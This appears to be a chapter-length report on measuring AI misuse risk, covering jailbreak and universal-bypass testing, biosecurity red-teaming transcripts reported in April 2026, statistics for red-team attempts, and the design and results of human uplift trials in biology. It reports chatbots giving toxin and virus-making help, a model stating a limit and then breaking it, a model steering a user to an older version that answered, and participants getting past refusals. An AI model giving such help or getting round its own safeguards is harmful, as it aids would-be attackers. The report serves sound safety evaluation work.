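OpenAI reported better figures for Astra, its most capable public model when it came out in September 2026. *Path to Astra* reports that the model refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cyber bypass tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison may overstate Astra's improvement, because the system card describes a fixed set of attacks of this kind that OpenAI had built to beat earlier models, so it expected those models to do badly. But half of the attacks came from an attacking program that had not helped to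 train Astra, which is a fairer test than using only familiar ones. The tests cover the model alone, without the classifiers that surround it in the product.

OpenAI also searched for new attacks on the whole system. Its testers could see Astra's reasoning and the internal safeguard rules, which outsiders can't, and one part of the automated search used about 200,000 GPU-hours. Old attacks no longer produced working exploits in the company's tests, but the search found new bypasses that got Astra to help develop exploits. OpenAI added protections against them. The company thinks some universal bypasses probably exist for any model of this kind, so it aims to make them slow and expensive to find.

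Automation could further reduce the effort needed to find universal bypasses. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* reports that in February 2026 the institute introduced an automated way of generating universal bypasses that worked against the best-defended systems. If attackers can get such tools, the hours of human effort needed to find a bypass will be a weaker measure of how safe a system is.

Some developers try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by removing it from the training data. In October 2026 the institute reported that this was effective and selective for open-weight protein models, but that further training by a user might undo it.

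### The biosecurity transcripts of April 2026

Most red-teaming transcripts stay private, but in April 2026 The New York Times reported on more than a dozen that scientists had shared with it. Some came from publicly available chatbots. Google's Gemini ranked pathogens by the damage they could do to livestock farming. Anthropic's Claude gave Esvelt a recipe for a new toxin meant for rodents, which he thought a biologist could fairly easily adapt to people. Another scientist asked a Google research tool how to make a virus that had once caused a pandemic and got 8,000 words of instructions. The instructions were not entirely accurate, but he believed they could still have helped someone significantly.

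The companies replied that the conversations were not detailed enough to let anyone cause harm. Alexandra Sanderford, who leads safety work at Anthropic, said there was an enormous difference between "plausible-sounding text" and what someone would need to act. Google said its own biologists had judged Esvelt's conversations with an earlier Gemini model to be harmless and the information in them public. OpenAI, which the newspaper is suing over copyright, said a ChatGPT example did not meaningfully increase anyone's ability to do harm.

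The newspaper asked seven other specialists to read the transcripts, which is good practice in such an exercise. Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University called some of the strategies for spreading infection "remarkably creative and realistic". Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert, thought the logistical advice could help skilled biologists, because experienced people often find it harder to turn a virus into a weapon than to make it. Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai in New York, compared building a virus to reassembling a Swiss watch and doubted that an amateur could do it at all, but he too was worried about experienced users.

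The companies' objection about ability is reasonable. Nobody tested the instructions in the transcripts, which would have been dangerous, and the article doesn't say how many conversations produced nothing useful. The people who supplied the transcripts also chose which ones to share. We therefore can't tell from the transcripts how often a chatbot gives dangerous help, or whether that help is better than what a patient person could find online.

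They are stronger evidence about safeguards. ChatGPT told Esvelt that it would not model how seeds, pollen or spores spread, because the result would be too easy to misuse, and then modelled how pollen would spread over a large city. The answer may not have been dangerous, but it broke the limit the model had just stated. Claude refused the newspaper's questions about an agricultural threat but suggested switching to an older version, which answered in detail. Anthropic said this was intentional, because older models were less likely to provide harmful information. Even so, testing only the newest model's safeguards will miss what users can get from older ones.

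Google said its newest models would no longer answer the more serious questions, including the one about the virus. That is an improvement, but it is easier to block a question that has appeared in a complaint than a new one from an attacker.

### What a few attempts can prove

If an expert gets a correct and complete answer to a dangerous question even once, that proves the model can produce one, however many other attempts fail. But it doesn't show how often the model would do so. AISI says it usually tests each red-teaming scenario only once, so a scenario that worked might work every time or one time in fifty. A success also doesn't show that the model helped more than a web search would have. Showing that requires a comparison with people who don't have access to the model.

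A run of failures is weaker evidence of a low success rate than people tend to think. Suppose the hospital experts make 30 attempts to get a complete attack plan and all of them fail. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that all 30 fail is (1 − *p*)³⁰. With a true rate of 10%, this is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. Thirty failures would be unlikely at that rate but still plausible, so the evaluators can't rule out a rate slightly below 10%.

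If experts make *n* independent attempts and none succeeds, the highest success rate still compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 3 comes from solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3, and for small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*. For 30 attempts, the limit is about 10% (9.5% by exact calculation). To lower it to 1%, the experts would need about 300 attempts without a success.

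Even 10% is probably too optimistic, because expert attempts are rarely independent. If three experts make ten attempts each, each expert will tend to reuse their own ideas, and all three may have had the same training. A common correction divides the number of attempts by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of attempts per expert and *r* is how strongly one expert's results resemble each other, from 0 to 1. With *r* at 0.5, the 30 attempts count as only about five independent ones (30 / 5.5), and five failures are compatible with a true rate as high as 45%. Evaluators would therefore learn more by adding experts with different backgrounds than by asking the same three to keep trying.

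Even a low rate of successful attacks may be too high for safeguards, since an attacker can keep trying. In one test of Astra, OpenAI counted the model as successful only if it gave no unsafe help in any of a set number of attacks. Under that rule, a model that gives unsafe help in 2% of independent attempts would have only about a 36% chance of passing a test of 50 attempts.

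## Designing a human uplift trial

Researchers run a human uplift trial to find out whether an AI model helps people more than a search engine would. They randomly assign participants to work with or without the model, give everyone the same task and compare how the two groups do. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may be more skilled or more determined to begin with.

### Difference or ratio

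Researchers can express uplift as the success rate with AI minus the success rate without it, or as the ratio of the two. Suppose novices have two weeks to fetch a file from a simulated hospital network, and 2% succeed with only web search while 6% succeed with web search and an AI model. The model's developer could truthfully report an increase of four percentage points, and a critic could truthfully call the same result a tripling.

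The difference in success rates is more useful for estimating harm. If 1,000 people tried the attack, a four-percentage-point rise would mean about 40 more successes, whether the rate went from 2% to 6% or from 50% to 54%. The ratio better shows when a rare ability has become more common. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, prefer the ratio partly because it lets researchers compare tasks measured in different units.

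But the ratio is unstable when few people succeed without AI. If nobody succeeds without it, the ratio is infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues would treat that as a sign that the model gives people a new ability. In a small trial, it may just be chance. If none of 20 controls succeeds, their true success rate could still be as high as 14%, so one success in the AI group would be very weak evidence of a new ability. Researchers should report both success rates and the size of each group, so that readers can calculate whichever figure they need.

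Either figure holds only for a particular group, task, model and period. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 guidelines drawn from fields such as medicine and economics, recommends stating all four in the claim. In the hospital example, the researchers might write that two weeks' access to the model without its safeguards raised novices' success rate from 2% with web search alone to 6%, and add the margin of error.

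### Participants

The choice between recruiting novices and experts should depend on the risk model. Novices suit a threshold like OpenAI's High level for biology, which is about people with basic training making a known threat, and they are much easier to find. To learn whether AI could help design a new weapon, researchers would need experts, who are scarce and expensive. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people with experience of running uplift studies. One of them had studied legal work with law students because practising lawyers cost too much. Researchers also can't recruit real terrorists, so misuse trials have to rely on substitutes with different motives.

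Uplift trials have recruited very different people as novices. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that the research organisation Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. Its 153 participants had little laboratory experience, but half came from biological fields. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions, and 47 people with a technical background did programming tasks. For the pilot described in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) recruited ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never done the kind of work involved.

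Recruiting an AI company's employees as participants is convenient but can distort the result. For *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed reporting standard, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) interviewed people who had run uplift studies in biology and chemistry. The interviewees warned that employees may be more technically skilled than many attackers, and that colleagues may help each other when the study is meant to measure individual performance. Several said it can help to collect data on participants' education, scientific background and experience with AI. If researchers have this data before the trial starts, they can spread skilled AI users evenly between the groups.

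### What the control group can use

If the control group has no tools, the trial shows only that AI is better than nothing. Attackers have the internet, so the control group should have it too. But web search now includes AI, because search engines show AI-generated answers and much of the content they find is also AI-generated. According to McCaslin and colleagues, Anthropic has addressed this by limiting its control groups to the online resources of 2023. Like OpenAI's 2021 baseline, this prevents a gradual rise in uplift over several models from being missed.

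Active Site's control group could use Google, Wikipedia and YouTube on laptops that the study provided. The organisers blocked AI models on the laptops and the network. They also blocked email and messaging. Participants could read discussion forums but not post in them.

Vaccaro and colleagues would add a third condition, in which the model does the task by itself. If the model does as well alone as people do with its help, the people may just be passing on its answers. If it does much better alone, they are not making full use of its abilities. This works for a written or computer task, but a chatbot can't do laboratory work by itself.

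### Tasks and endpoints

Writing a plan is the cheapest and safest task to set, and it lets participants choose any method. But many of the practitioners McCaslin and colleagues interviewed thought such plans were a highly dubious stand-in for a real attack. Someone can copy a good plan without being able to carry it out.

Laboratory work tests practical skills that a written plan does not. While preparing the Los Alamos pilot, Romero-Severson and colleagues tried a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak, and it kept telling volunteers to press a red button on machines that had no red button. A written exercise probably would not have revealed this error. In cyber security, a computer task can be much closer to real conditions, although one of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees worried that the simulated systems were not realistic enough.

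The task also has to be the right difficulty. Romero-Severson and colleagues want one that hardly any controls can finish, because if most people succeed without AI, there is little room for improvement. Their own task was too easy, and they suggest making such tasks harder with time limits or mislabelled samples. But if a task is so hard that almost nobody in either group finishes it, the trial has too few successes to compare.

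Active Site's main endpoint, the result it had chosen in advance for judging the trial, was of this harder kind. Participants had to complete three core laboratory tasks that model how a virus is made, and only 6.6% of controls did. The organisers also recorded an earlier milestone for each task, which gave some information about people who got only part of the way. As another remedy, Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend dividing the work into segments that people can attempt even if they failed the one before.

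Naming a single main endpoint also protects against false positives. If a model has no effect and researchers test 20 independent outcomes at the usual 5% level, they have a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of finding at least one statistically significant result.

### Safeguards, training, pay and duration

Like red teaming, an uplift trial needs a model without safeguards to measure the model's full ability. Active Site's participants used models with the safety classifiers turned off. A trial with safeguards on would show how much the product helps a user who doesn't try to get around them.

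Most practitioners interviewed by McCaslin and colleagues thought that participants in a test of a model's full ability should either know how to use AI or get some training. The control group should get the same training, because a lesson in prompting for biology can also teach some biology. Active Site gave all its participants four hours of AI training before assigning them to groups.

Pay is meant to stand in for an attacker's determination. McCaslin and colleagues suggest an hourly wage that suits participants' skills, plus bonuses for reaching milestones, but bonuses give the control group a reason to cheat. Romero-Severson and colleagues add that pay should not be so high that people feel unable to refuse.

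A trial lasting a few days can be finished before a model is released, but people may need weeks to learn a skill. Active Site's trial ran for eight weeks, with 39 four-hour sessions. The model may also change during a long trial. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that a public model had begun refusing more requests while the team was still preparing its study. If this happens midway through a trial, early and late participants are in effect using different products, so researchers should ask the company to keep one version available throughout.

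### Graders and safety

Participants will inevitably know whether they have an AI model, and those who expect it to help may try harder. Graders can work without knowing which participants had one, as Active Site's did. The guidelines recommend removing identifying details from the work, shuffling it and checking how closely graders agree. They also suggest giving the control group the same screen layout without the AI features, so that the trial doesn't measure the benefit of a better interface.

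*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes a small trial in which AI agents helped people reproduce published research. All five participants co-authored the paper, so they may have behaved in ways that favored the results they hoped for. They published detailed logs of their sessions so that others can check their work, but the logs don't remove this possible bias.

An ethics board should review the plan before anyone takes part. The materials should be harmless. Romero-Severson and colleagues also rule out any task in which a likely mistake could create a hazard, and say someone should watch the participants at all times. The observers need clear rules on when to step in, because helping can spoil the result. In the Los Alamos pilot, experts advised participants who got stuck, so we can't tell from it how many people in the control group would have finished without help.

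### How trials go wrong

**Some controls use AI anyway.** Controls in a drug trial probably can't buy the experimental drug, but anyone can open a chatbot at home. Suppose AI raises success from 10% to 20%, and 30% of controls secretly use it and benefit just as much. The control group's success rate then rises to 13%, and the measured uplift falls from ten points to seven. Four of Active Site's 76 controls admitted to occasional use, and leaving them out did not change the conclusions. More may have used it, since people don't always admit to breaking the rules. Researchers told Paskov and colleagues that they would use restricted laptops, keep the two groups apart and offer an "amnesty" afterwards, when people could admit to using AI without a penalty.

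**Participants don't get all the help a model can give.** Photographs can help a model diagnose a failing experiment, but 40% of participants in the Active Site trial's AI group never uploaded an image, according to METR, one of whose researchers helped to run the trial. A trial therefore measures the model and its users together. The people who used the model heavily may also have been the most determined, so counting only them could be misleading. The guidelines recommend comparing all participants by the group they were assigned to, then separately estimating the effect on those who actually used the model. Neither figure shows what people could do with the same model after several years of practice, which matters most if the company publishes the weights, because it can't take them back.

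A proxy task can omit hard steps. Active Site's participants had a fully equipped laboratory, so the trial couldn't test whether AI would help a lone attacker obtain one. The trial also stopped short of turning a virus into a weapon, a stage that Jens Kuhn, the bioweapons expert who read the *New York Times* transcripts, thinks experienced people often find harder. Vaccaro and colleagues propose checking whether results on a proxy task predict results on similar tasks, and relying on the proxy only if it explains more than a quarter of the variation. This would expose a poor proxy, but nobody can safely check the proxy against a real weapon.

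**People drop out.** Suppose 10 of 100 people in the control group succeed and 40 of the others give up early. Counting only the 60 who stayed would raise the group's success rate from 10% to 17%, which could hide a real benefit of AI. Active Site counted the 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions as failures. They were split almost evenly between the AI group (13) and the control group (12), which makes it less likely that dropout distorted the comparison.

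### How many people a trial needs

Researchers have to choose the smallest uplift they want to be able to detect, and then recruit enough people to detect it. Two other choices affect the number. The significance level is the chance of a false positive if AI has no effect, usually 5%. Power is the chance of detecting the uplift if it is real, usually at least 80%. The number of people needed in each group is approximately

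*n* = (*a* + *b*)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ is the success rate without AI and *p*₂ the rate with it. For a two-sided test at the 5% level *a* is 1.96, and for 80% power *b* is 0.84. With Active Site's control rate of 6.6%, a trial that could detect a doubling to 13.2% would need

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.0616 + 0.1146) / 0.066² ≈ 320

people per group, or about 640 in all. Active Site had 77 people in its AI group and 76 controls. With 77 per group, a trial can reliably detect only a rise to about 22%.

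| Success without AI | Success with AI | Significance level | Power | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.6% | 33% (five times as high) | 5% | 95% | about 50 |
| 6.6% | 22% | 5% | 80% | about 77 |
| 6.6% | 13.2% (double) | 5% | 80% | about 320 |
| 6.6% | 13.2% (double) | 5% | 95% | about 530 |
| 6.6% | 13.2% (double) | 0.5% | 80% | about 540 |
| 30% | 60% (double) | 5% | 80% | about 40 |

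The formula assumes that chance variation follows a bell curve, so it is less accurate when successes are rare, such as when a group has only five. A common correction raises the 320 to about 350.

Most trials are much smaller than this. The studies Paskov and colleagues discussed had a median of 110 participants, and *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists two laboratory trials with eight and ten. The table suggests that using an easier task would be cheaper than recruiting hundreds more people. If 30% of controls can finish the task, about 40 people per group are enough to detect a doubling of that rate. The researchers would have to make sure that the easier task still includes the step they are worried about.

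Methodologists disagree about whether false alarms or missed dangers are the worse error. The guidelines recommend a significance level of 0.5% for new claims about the effects of AI, because false positives could set bad precedents in a young field. With 320 people per group, a trial using that level would miss a real doubling about half the time. Vaccaro and colleagues think missing a danger is worse, and ask for 95% power at the ordinary 5% level. Their position makes more sense for early warning, at least when a positive result leads to more testing rather than an immediate ban.

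They also warn against reading "no significant difference" as "no uplift". The 95% interval for Active Site's main ratio ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial could not rule out a doubling. To show that a model is harmless in this respect, researchers have to set the largest acceptable uplift beforehand and then show that the real uplift is smaller. If that limit were five percentage points and the model truly had no effect, they would need about 300 people per group.

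### Whether to rely on significance tests

Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that uplift trials should not depend on statistical significance. They say that people differ too much in aptitude and motivation, and success is too hard to measure, for one test to settle the matter, and that regulators and developers don't yet need a single yes-or-no answer. Romero-Severson's team would rather have researchers record which mistakes people make at each stage and how they use the model. The red-button episode, for example, gave the team the idea that a model could refuse to give detailed instructions for operating laboratory equipment, a safeguard that a significance test would not have revealed.

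They also suggest, as a rule of thumb, setting the size of the AI group to one divided by the chance that an attacker gives up after a failed attempt. If that chance is 1%, the group needs at least 100 people, with the aim of catching successes that happen about 1% of the time. But a group of 100 has only a 63% chance of producing at least one such success. Researchers would need about 300 people to raise that chance to 95%.

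They are right that observation can explain how a model helps, and a trial with five people per group is unlikely to produce a statistically significant result anyway. But their claim about yes-or-no answers is weaker, because companies do make yes-or-no decisions. Under OpenAI's framework, for example, a model either reaches the High threshold or it doesn't, and needs strong safeguards if it does. A company with a release date to meet could also easily pick out the reassuring parts of a detailed description.

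Preregistering the main endpoint and the analysis makes it harder to choose them after seeing the results. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that government institutes keep the plans for trials on dangerous topics in a restricted archive and review them before the trials start. Researchers can also register predictions of the results. Active Site's result surprised most of the biology experts and skilled forecasters who had made predictions, and several people lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat.

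Researchers can test a hypothesis and describe their data in the same trial. In Active Site's study, Hong and colleagues preregistered the main test and, after seeing how few people had finished, ran a further analysis that pooled all five tasks. They labelled this analysis as post hoc, so readers know to give it less weight.

### Running trials often enough

By the time a trial is published, the models it tested may be out of date. Active Site finished its trial in August 2025 and published the results in February 2026, and companies launched four new frontier models while the trial was running. The main lesson METR drew from the experience is that rigorous trials don't fit into the days or few weeks between the end of training and a release. It proposes running them about twice a year and using the results to check the quick tests that companies run on every model. This works only if a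 company can tighten its safeguards after a release, so it does not suit models whose weights are public.

Vaccaro and colleagues propose estimating a new model's uplift from its scores on question sets, using an equation fitted to earlier trials. Few large trials exist so far, so these estimates would be rough at first.

METR's second lesson is that skilled staff are harder to find than money. The trial cost $1.9 million, about as much as a leading set of biology questions, but it took four people more than a year. METR adds that once participants are in place, giving them another model costs little. That is true if everyone can use all the models, as Active Site's AI group could, but then the trial can't show which model helped. Measuring each model separately would take another group of participants for each one.

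METR also expects trials with expert teams to be much harder to run, because success at new research is difficult to define. It wants researchers to start piloting them now. It thinks a trial should be weighed alongside other evidence, since participants may get less out of a model than determined attackers would. Filters against biological misuse can take months to build, so a company that starts only after a worrying trial result will probably finish them too late.

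## What human uplift trials have found

Novices who could use AI models from mid-2025 answered difficult biology questions several times as accurately as novices who had only the internet. But in the one large laboratory trial, which used models from the same period, access to AI made no clear difference to how many people finished the work. An evaluator's decision to raise an alarm might therefore have depended on whether they had run only written trials or only the laboratory trial.

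### The first trials

The American think tank RAND ran one of the earliest uplift trials, using language models available in the summer of 2023. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes how 15 teams of three researchers played malicious groups, such as a doomsday cult, and wrote plans for a biological attack. The main comparison covered 12 of the teams, three in each of four scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and the other two also had a language model, a different one for each team. Teams had seven weeks, and each person could work up to 80 hours.

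Four biology experts and four security experts scored each plan from 1 to 9 on whether the biology would work and whether the group could carry out the operation. RAND combined the two scores with a geometric mean (the square root of their product), so that a high score on one could not make up for a very low score on the other. A plan that scored 9 for biology and 1 for operations would get 3 overall, whereas an ordinary average would give it 5.

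Teams with one of the models scored 0.12 points higher than the internet-only teams, and teams with the other scored 0.56 points lower. Neither difference was statistically significant. Mouton and colleagues concluded that the models could not help with planning such an attack. Four teams per condition are too few to support that conclusion, especially since the researchers also thought that differences between the teams probably affected the scores much more than access to a model did.

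OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial with 50 biologists who had PhDs and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. All of them could use the internet, and half of each group also had GPT-4. Each person did five written tasks in a supervised session of up to five hours, with one task for each stage from choosing a biological threat to releasing it. Graders scored the answers out of ten without knowing which came from people with GPT-4.

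GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 points for the experts and 0.25 points for the students. Neither increase was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons, which was as many as 50 (five measures, five tasks and two groups). The correction divides the usual 5% significance threshold by the number of comparisons, so the threshold for 50 would be 0.1%. According to a footnote, the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if OpenAI had tested nothing else, so the company could have reported a positive result if it had named total accuracy in advance as its only endpoint.

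The experts gained more than the students, but OpenAI gave only the experts a helpful-only version of GPT-4, so we can't tell how much of the gap came from expertise and how much from the model. About 10% of the students' conversations contained a refusal, compared with about 1% of the experts', and students with GPT-4 spent a noticeable amount of time trying to get around its safeguards.

Walsh (2024) argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that neither trial was conclusive and that both were more useful as guides to designing better research. The models they tested are also long out of date. OpenAI's staff found dangerous information online more easily than they had expected, and concluded that a lack of laboratory access or expertise was more likely to hold back would-be attackers than a lack of information. Later trials took up this observation.

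### Active Site's laboratory trial

Active Site tested those practical skills by having 153 novices work in a laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Hong and colleagues set them five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants first learned to measure tiny amounts of liquid. They then tried the three core tasks, which were to keep human cells growing, assemble pieces of DNA, and produce a virus that cannot copy itself. The last task was to measure RNA.

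The organisers told participants what to achieve but didn't give them a protocol or show them how to use the equipment. Participants had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Besides the internet, the AI group could use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

Four of the 77 people with AI finished all three core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few finishers, chance matters a great deal. Two more successes in the AI group would have raised its rate to 7.8%, above the control group's. The researchers had planned the trial for success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without, and the experts and forecasters they surveyed had predicted 27% and 12%. At the control group's actual success rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

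Active Site also published the results for each task:

| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small amounts of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Keeping human cells growing (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The clearest difference was in growing cells. The AI group succeeded about six days sooner on average and needed fewer attempts, although the difference in success rates narrowly missed significance (p = 0.059). The difference was significant among participants who attended nearly every session, where 80% succeeded with AI and 63% without. That result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the analysis excludes people who dropped out and was one of several the researchers ran.

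Hong and colleagues also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps and found that the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. The steps within a task are not independent, because anyone who reached a late step had already completed the earlier ones. A few extra people who got far could therefore put the AI group ahead on many steps. Still, the pattern suggests that AI helped people start the work and get further with it, even if they didn't finish.

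To make better use of these partial successes, the researchers fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together, allowing for differences in task difficulty and people's skill. They estimated that AI would multiply a novice's chance of success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4 (from 10% to 14%, for example), with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. It is therefore plausible that AI slightly reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it, but a fivefold increase looks very unlikely. For the three core tasks together, the estimate was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

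The chat logs help explain the uneven results. The models gave participants usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells. To assemble DNA, participants needed the models to analyse genetic sequences and recommend the right fragments and chemicals, which the models frequently got wrong. Participants with AI requested their first materials sooner than those without it, but were no more likely to request the right ones.

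Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups did the same tasks and reported similar frustration, so the AI users' disappointment was probably due at least partly to the models.

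Even the nine people who finished the core tasks did not show that they could make a virus on their own. They did each task separately and received some of the materials ready-made, including the DNA for the last core task, so they never had to use their own results from one task in the next.

### The Los Alamos pilot

Romero-Severson and colleagues had run a similar trial with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory. Participants had to get bacteria to take up a piece of DNA and make a harmless protein, which took about three days. Five could use OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five had only the internet.

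Three of the five people with AI finished on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. Even if AI had no effect, a result at least this favourable to it would occur about 26% of the time. There are 210 ways to pick which four of the ten people succeed, and in 55 of them at least three are in the AI group.

The result after a second attempt is unclear because the paper describes one more success in the control group, which would make two out of five, but gives the total as three. Participants said o1's answers were so long and detailed that reading them slowed the experiment down, which may be the more useful finding.

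### Trials on paper and on computers

AI made a much bigger difference in a trial by Scale AI and SecureBio. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, 57 novices worked on questions and programming problems from eight task sets and had up to 13 hours for the longest. People with AI could use several models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, and compare their answers. The control group could use the internet, but without AI summaries.

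The novices with AI did better on seven of the eight sets. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about practical problems in virology laboratories, they scored 27.7%, compared with 5.1% for the control group and 22.2% for expert virologists. On a similar test about human pathogens, they scored 41.3%, compared with 10.4% for the control group and 31.0% for experts. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison may be unfair to them if the novices had longer.

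The paper's summary describes the novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio. Odds are the chance of a correct answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. A novice who is right 5% of the time has odds of 5 to 95, or about 0.053. Multiplying this by 4.16 gives odds of about 0.22, or an accuracy of about 18%, which is roughly three and a half times as high. This is still a large effect, although the six written sets are based on the work of just ten people.

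The safeguards seem to have done little to stop the participants with AI. About 90% of them gave no sign of trouble getting information past the models' refusals. This is based on their notes and answers, so some may have had difficulties they didn't mention. The paper also found that participants with AI were still far too sure of themselves. When they said they were 100% confident, they were right about 45% of the time. In a real project, acting on a wrong answer with that much confidence could waste weeks of work.

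UK AISI found an effect of similar size for a single, more specific task. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, novices with AI were almost five times as likely as those with only the internet to write a feasible protocol for recovering a virus. But the novices only wrote protocols, and Active Site's trial shows how much can go wrong between writing a protocol and recovering a virus.

### Anthropic's trials

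Anthropic has used uplift trials to choose safeguards for its models. In early 2025 it reported that AI helped novices a little in planning how to acquire a biological weapon, but even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail. Claude Opus 4 gave people notably more help, which contributed to Anthropic's decision to release it under stricter safeguards. This is one of the few cases where an uplift trial has clearly affected a release.

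The company later tested experts. According to its system card for Claude Opus 4.5, biologists with PhDs did 1.97 times as well on a written virus-reconstruction task with the model as with the internet alone. In a 2026 trial with 33 participants, described in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, people with AI scored 0.64 out of 1, compared with 0.37 for people without it. The difference was statistically significant, but even the best plans were not fully viable.

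These trials suggest that AI can help people who already know a lot of biology, at least with written tasks. But the trials were small, and Anthropic ran them on its own products.

The table compares the main trials, including Anthropic's from 2026.

| Trial | Participants | AI model | Control group | Task and endpoint | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues (RAND) | 45 researchers in 15 teams | Two models from summer 2023 | Internet | Written attack plan, scored for viability from 1 to 9 | +0.12 with one model, −0.56 with the other; neither significant |
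| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 experts, 50 students | GPT-4, helpful-only for the experts | Internet | Five written tasks, accuracy out of 10 | +0.88 for experts, +0.25 for students; not significant after correction |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | 10 laboratory novices | o1 | Internet | Bacteria that make a harmless protein, first attempt | 3 of 5 with AI, 1 of 5 without |
| Hong and colleagues (Active Site) | 153 novices | Frontier models of mid-2025 | Internet | Three core laboratory tasks, all completed | 5.2% with AI, 6.6% without; not significant |
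| *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* | 57 novices | Several, mostly from the first half of 2025 | Internet | Eight sets of written and programming tasks, accuracy | About 5% without AI, over 17% with it |
| UK AISI | Novices | Language models available by 2025 | Internet | Feasible written protocol for recovering a virus | Almost five times as likely with AI |
| Anthropic, 2026 | 33 people, including biologists with PhDs | Claude Mythos Preview and others | Internet | Written virology plan, scored from 0 to 1 | 0.64 with AI, 0.37 without |

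### Why the results differ

Active Site found much less uplift than Scale AI and SecureBio did, although both trials tested novices and used frontier models from the same months of 2025. The obvious difference is that Active Site's participants had to make physical laboratory procedures work. A novice can copy a model's answer into a form without understanding it, but at a laboratory bench they have to interpret the answer and notice when something is going wrong. Videos may be better than text at showing what healthy cells look like, which would explain why participants valued YouTube so highly.

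Lack of manual skill is only part of the explanation. AI seemed to help most with growing cells, which takes careful handling and a trained eye. The AI group did worst, relative to the controls, at assembling DNA, where the models made mistakes in work they could do entirely on a computer. If newer models make fewer of these mistakes, laboratory uplift could rise even if people's manual skills don't improve.

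Some of the contrast also comes from the choice of measure, because the two results are much closer in percentage points than as ratios. On the Virology Capabilities Test, AI multiplied novices' scores by more than five, but the scores started very low, so the gain was about 23 percentage points. In growing cells, the ratio was only 1.25, but the gain was about 14 points.

How much AI adds also depends on what people can find without it. In one of the eight computer-based task sets, a virology design problem, the organisers gave every participant the key scientific paper. The control group scored 58% and the AI group 53%, a difference that was not statistically significant. On this problem, AI may help mainly by finding the right paper. But the organisers accidentally left out part of the instructions, and the models sometimes refused to help, so this result needs repeating.

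Newer models probably help more. Experts in OpenAI's trial gained less than one point out of ten from using GPT-4, while participants in Anthropic's 2026 trial gained the equivalent of 2.7 points. The trials used different tasks and scoring, so these results don't establish a trend, but they are consistent with the rapid improvement in models' own test scores.

No one appears to have published a laboratory trial using models released in 2026. Participants in Active Site's trial had GPT-5 for only the last two weeks and did most of their work with models that companies have since replaced several times. The trial is therefore good evidence about mid-2025, but only weak evidence about the models people use now.

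### When the model does better alone

People using a model often scored lower than the model did alone. On a test of molecular biology, novices with AI scored 25.3%, while models alone scored 49.2%. On LAB-Bench, a set of questions about biology research, the figures were 42.2% and 60.5%. On both tests, many participants would have scored higher by submitting a good model's answers unchanged.

One reason is that novices found it hard to tell good answers from bad ones. In the Scale AI and SecureBio trial, 83% of participants with AI tried to check the models' answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when those answers differed. Someone who knows little virology can easily replace a correct answer with a wrong one while checking it. Participants who deferred more to the models tended to score higher.

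The effect did not appear on every test. On the human pathogen test, novices with AI did about as well as the average model. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, they scored 27.8%, compared with 21.1% for the best model alone. Some participants had an possible advantage over the models because they had found the exact questions posted online, and the organisers stopped collecting data on that test early when they learned of it. The organisers still took the result as a sign that people add something on more open-ended questions.

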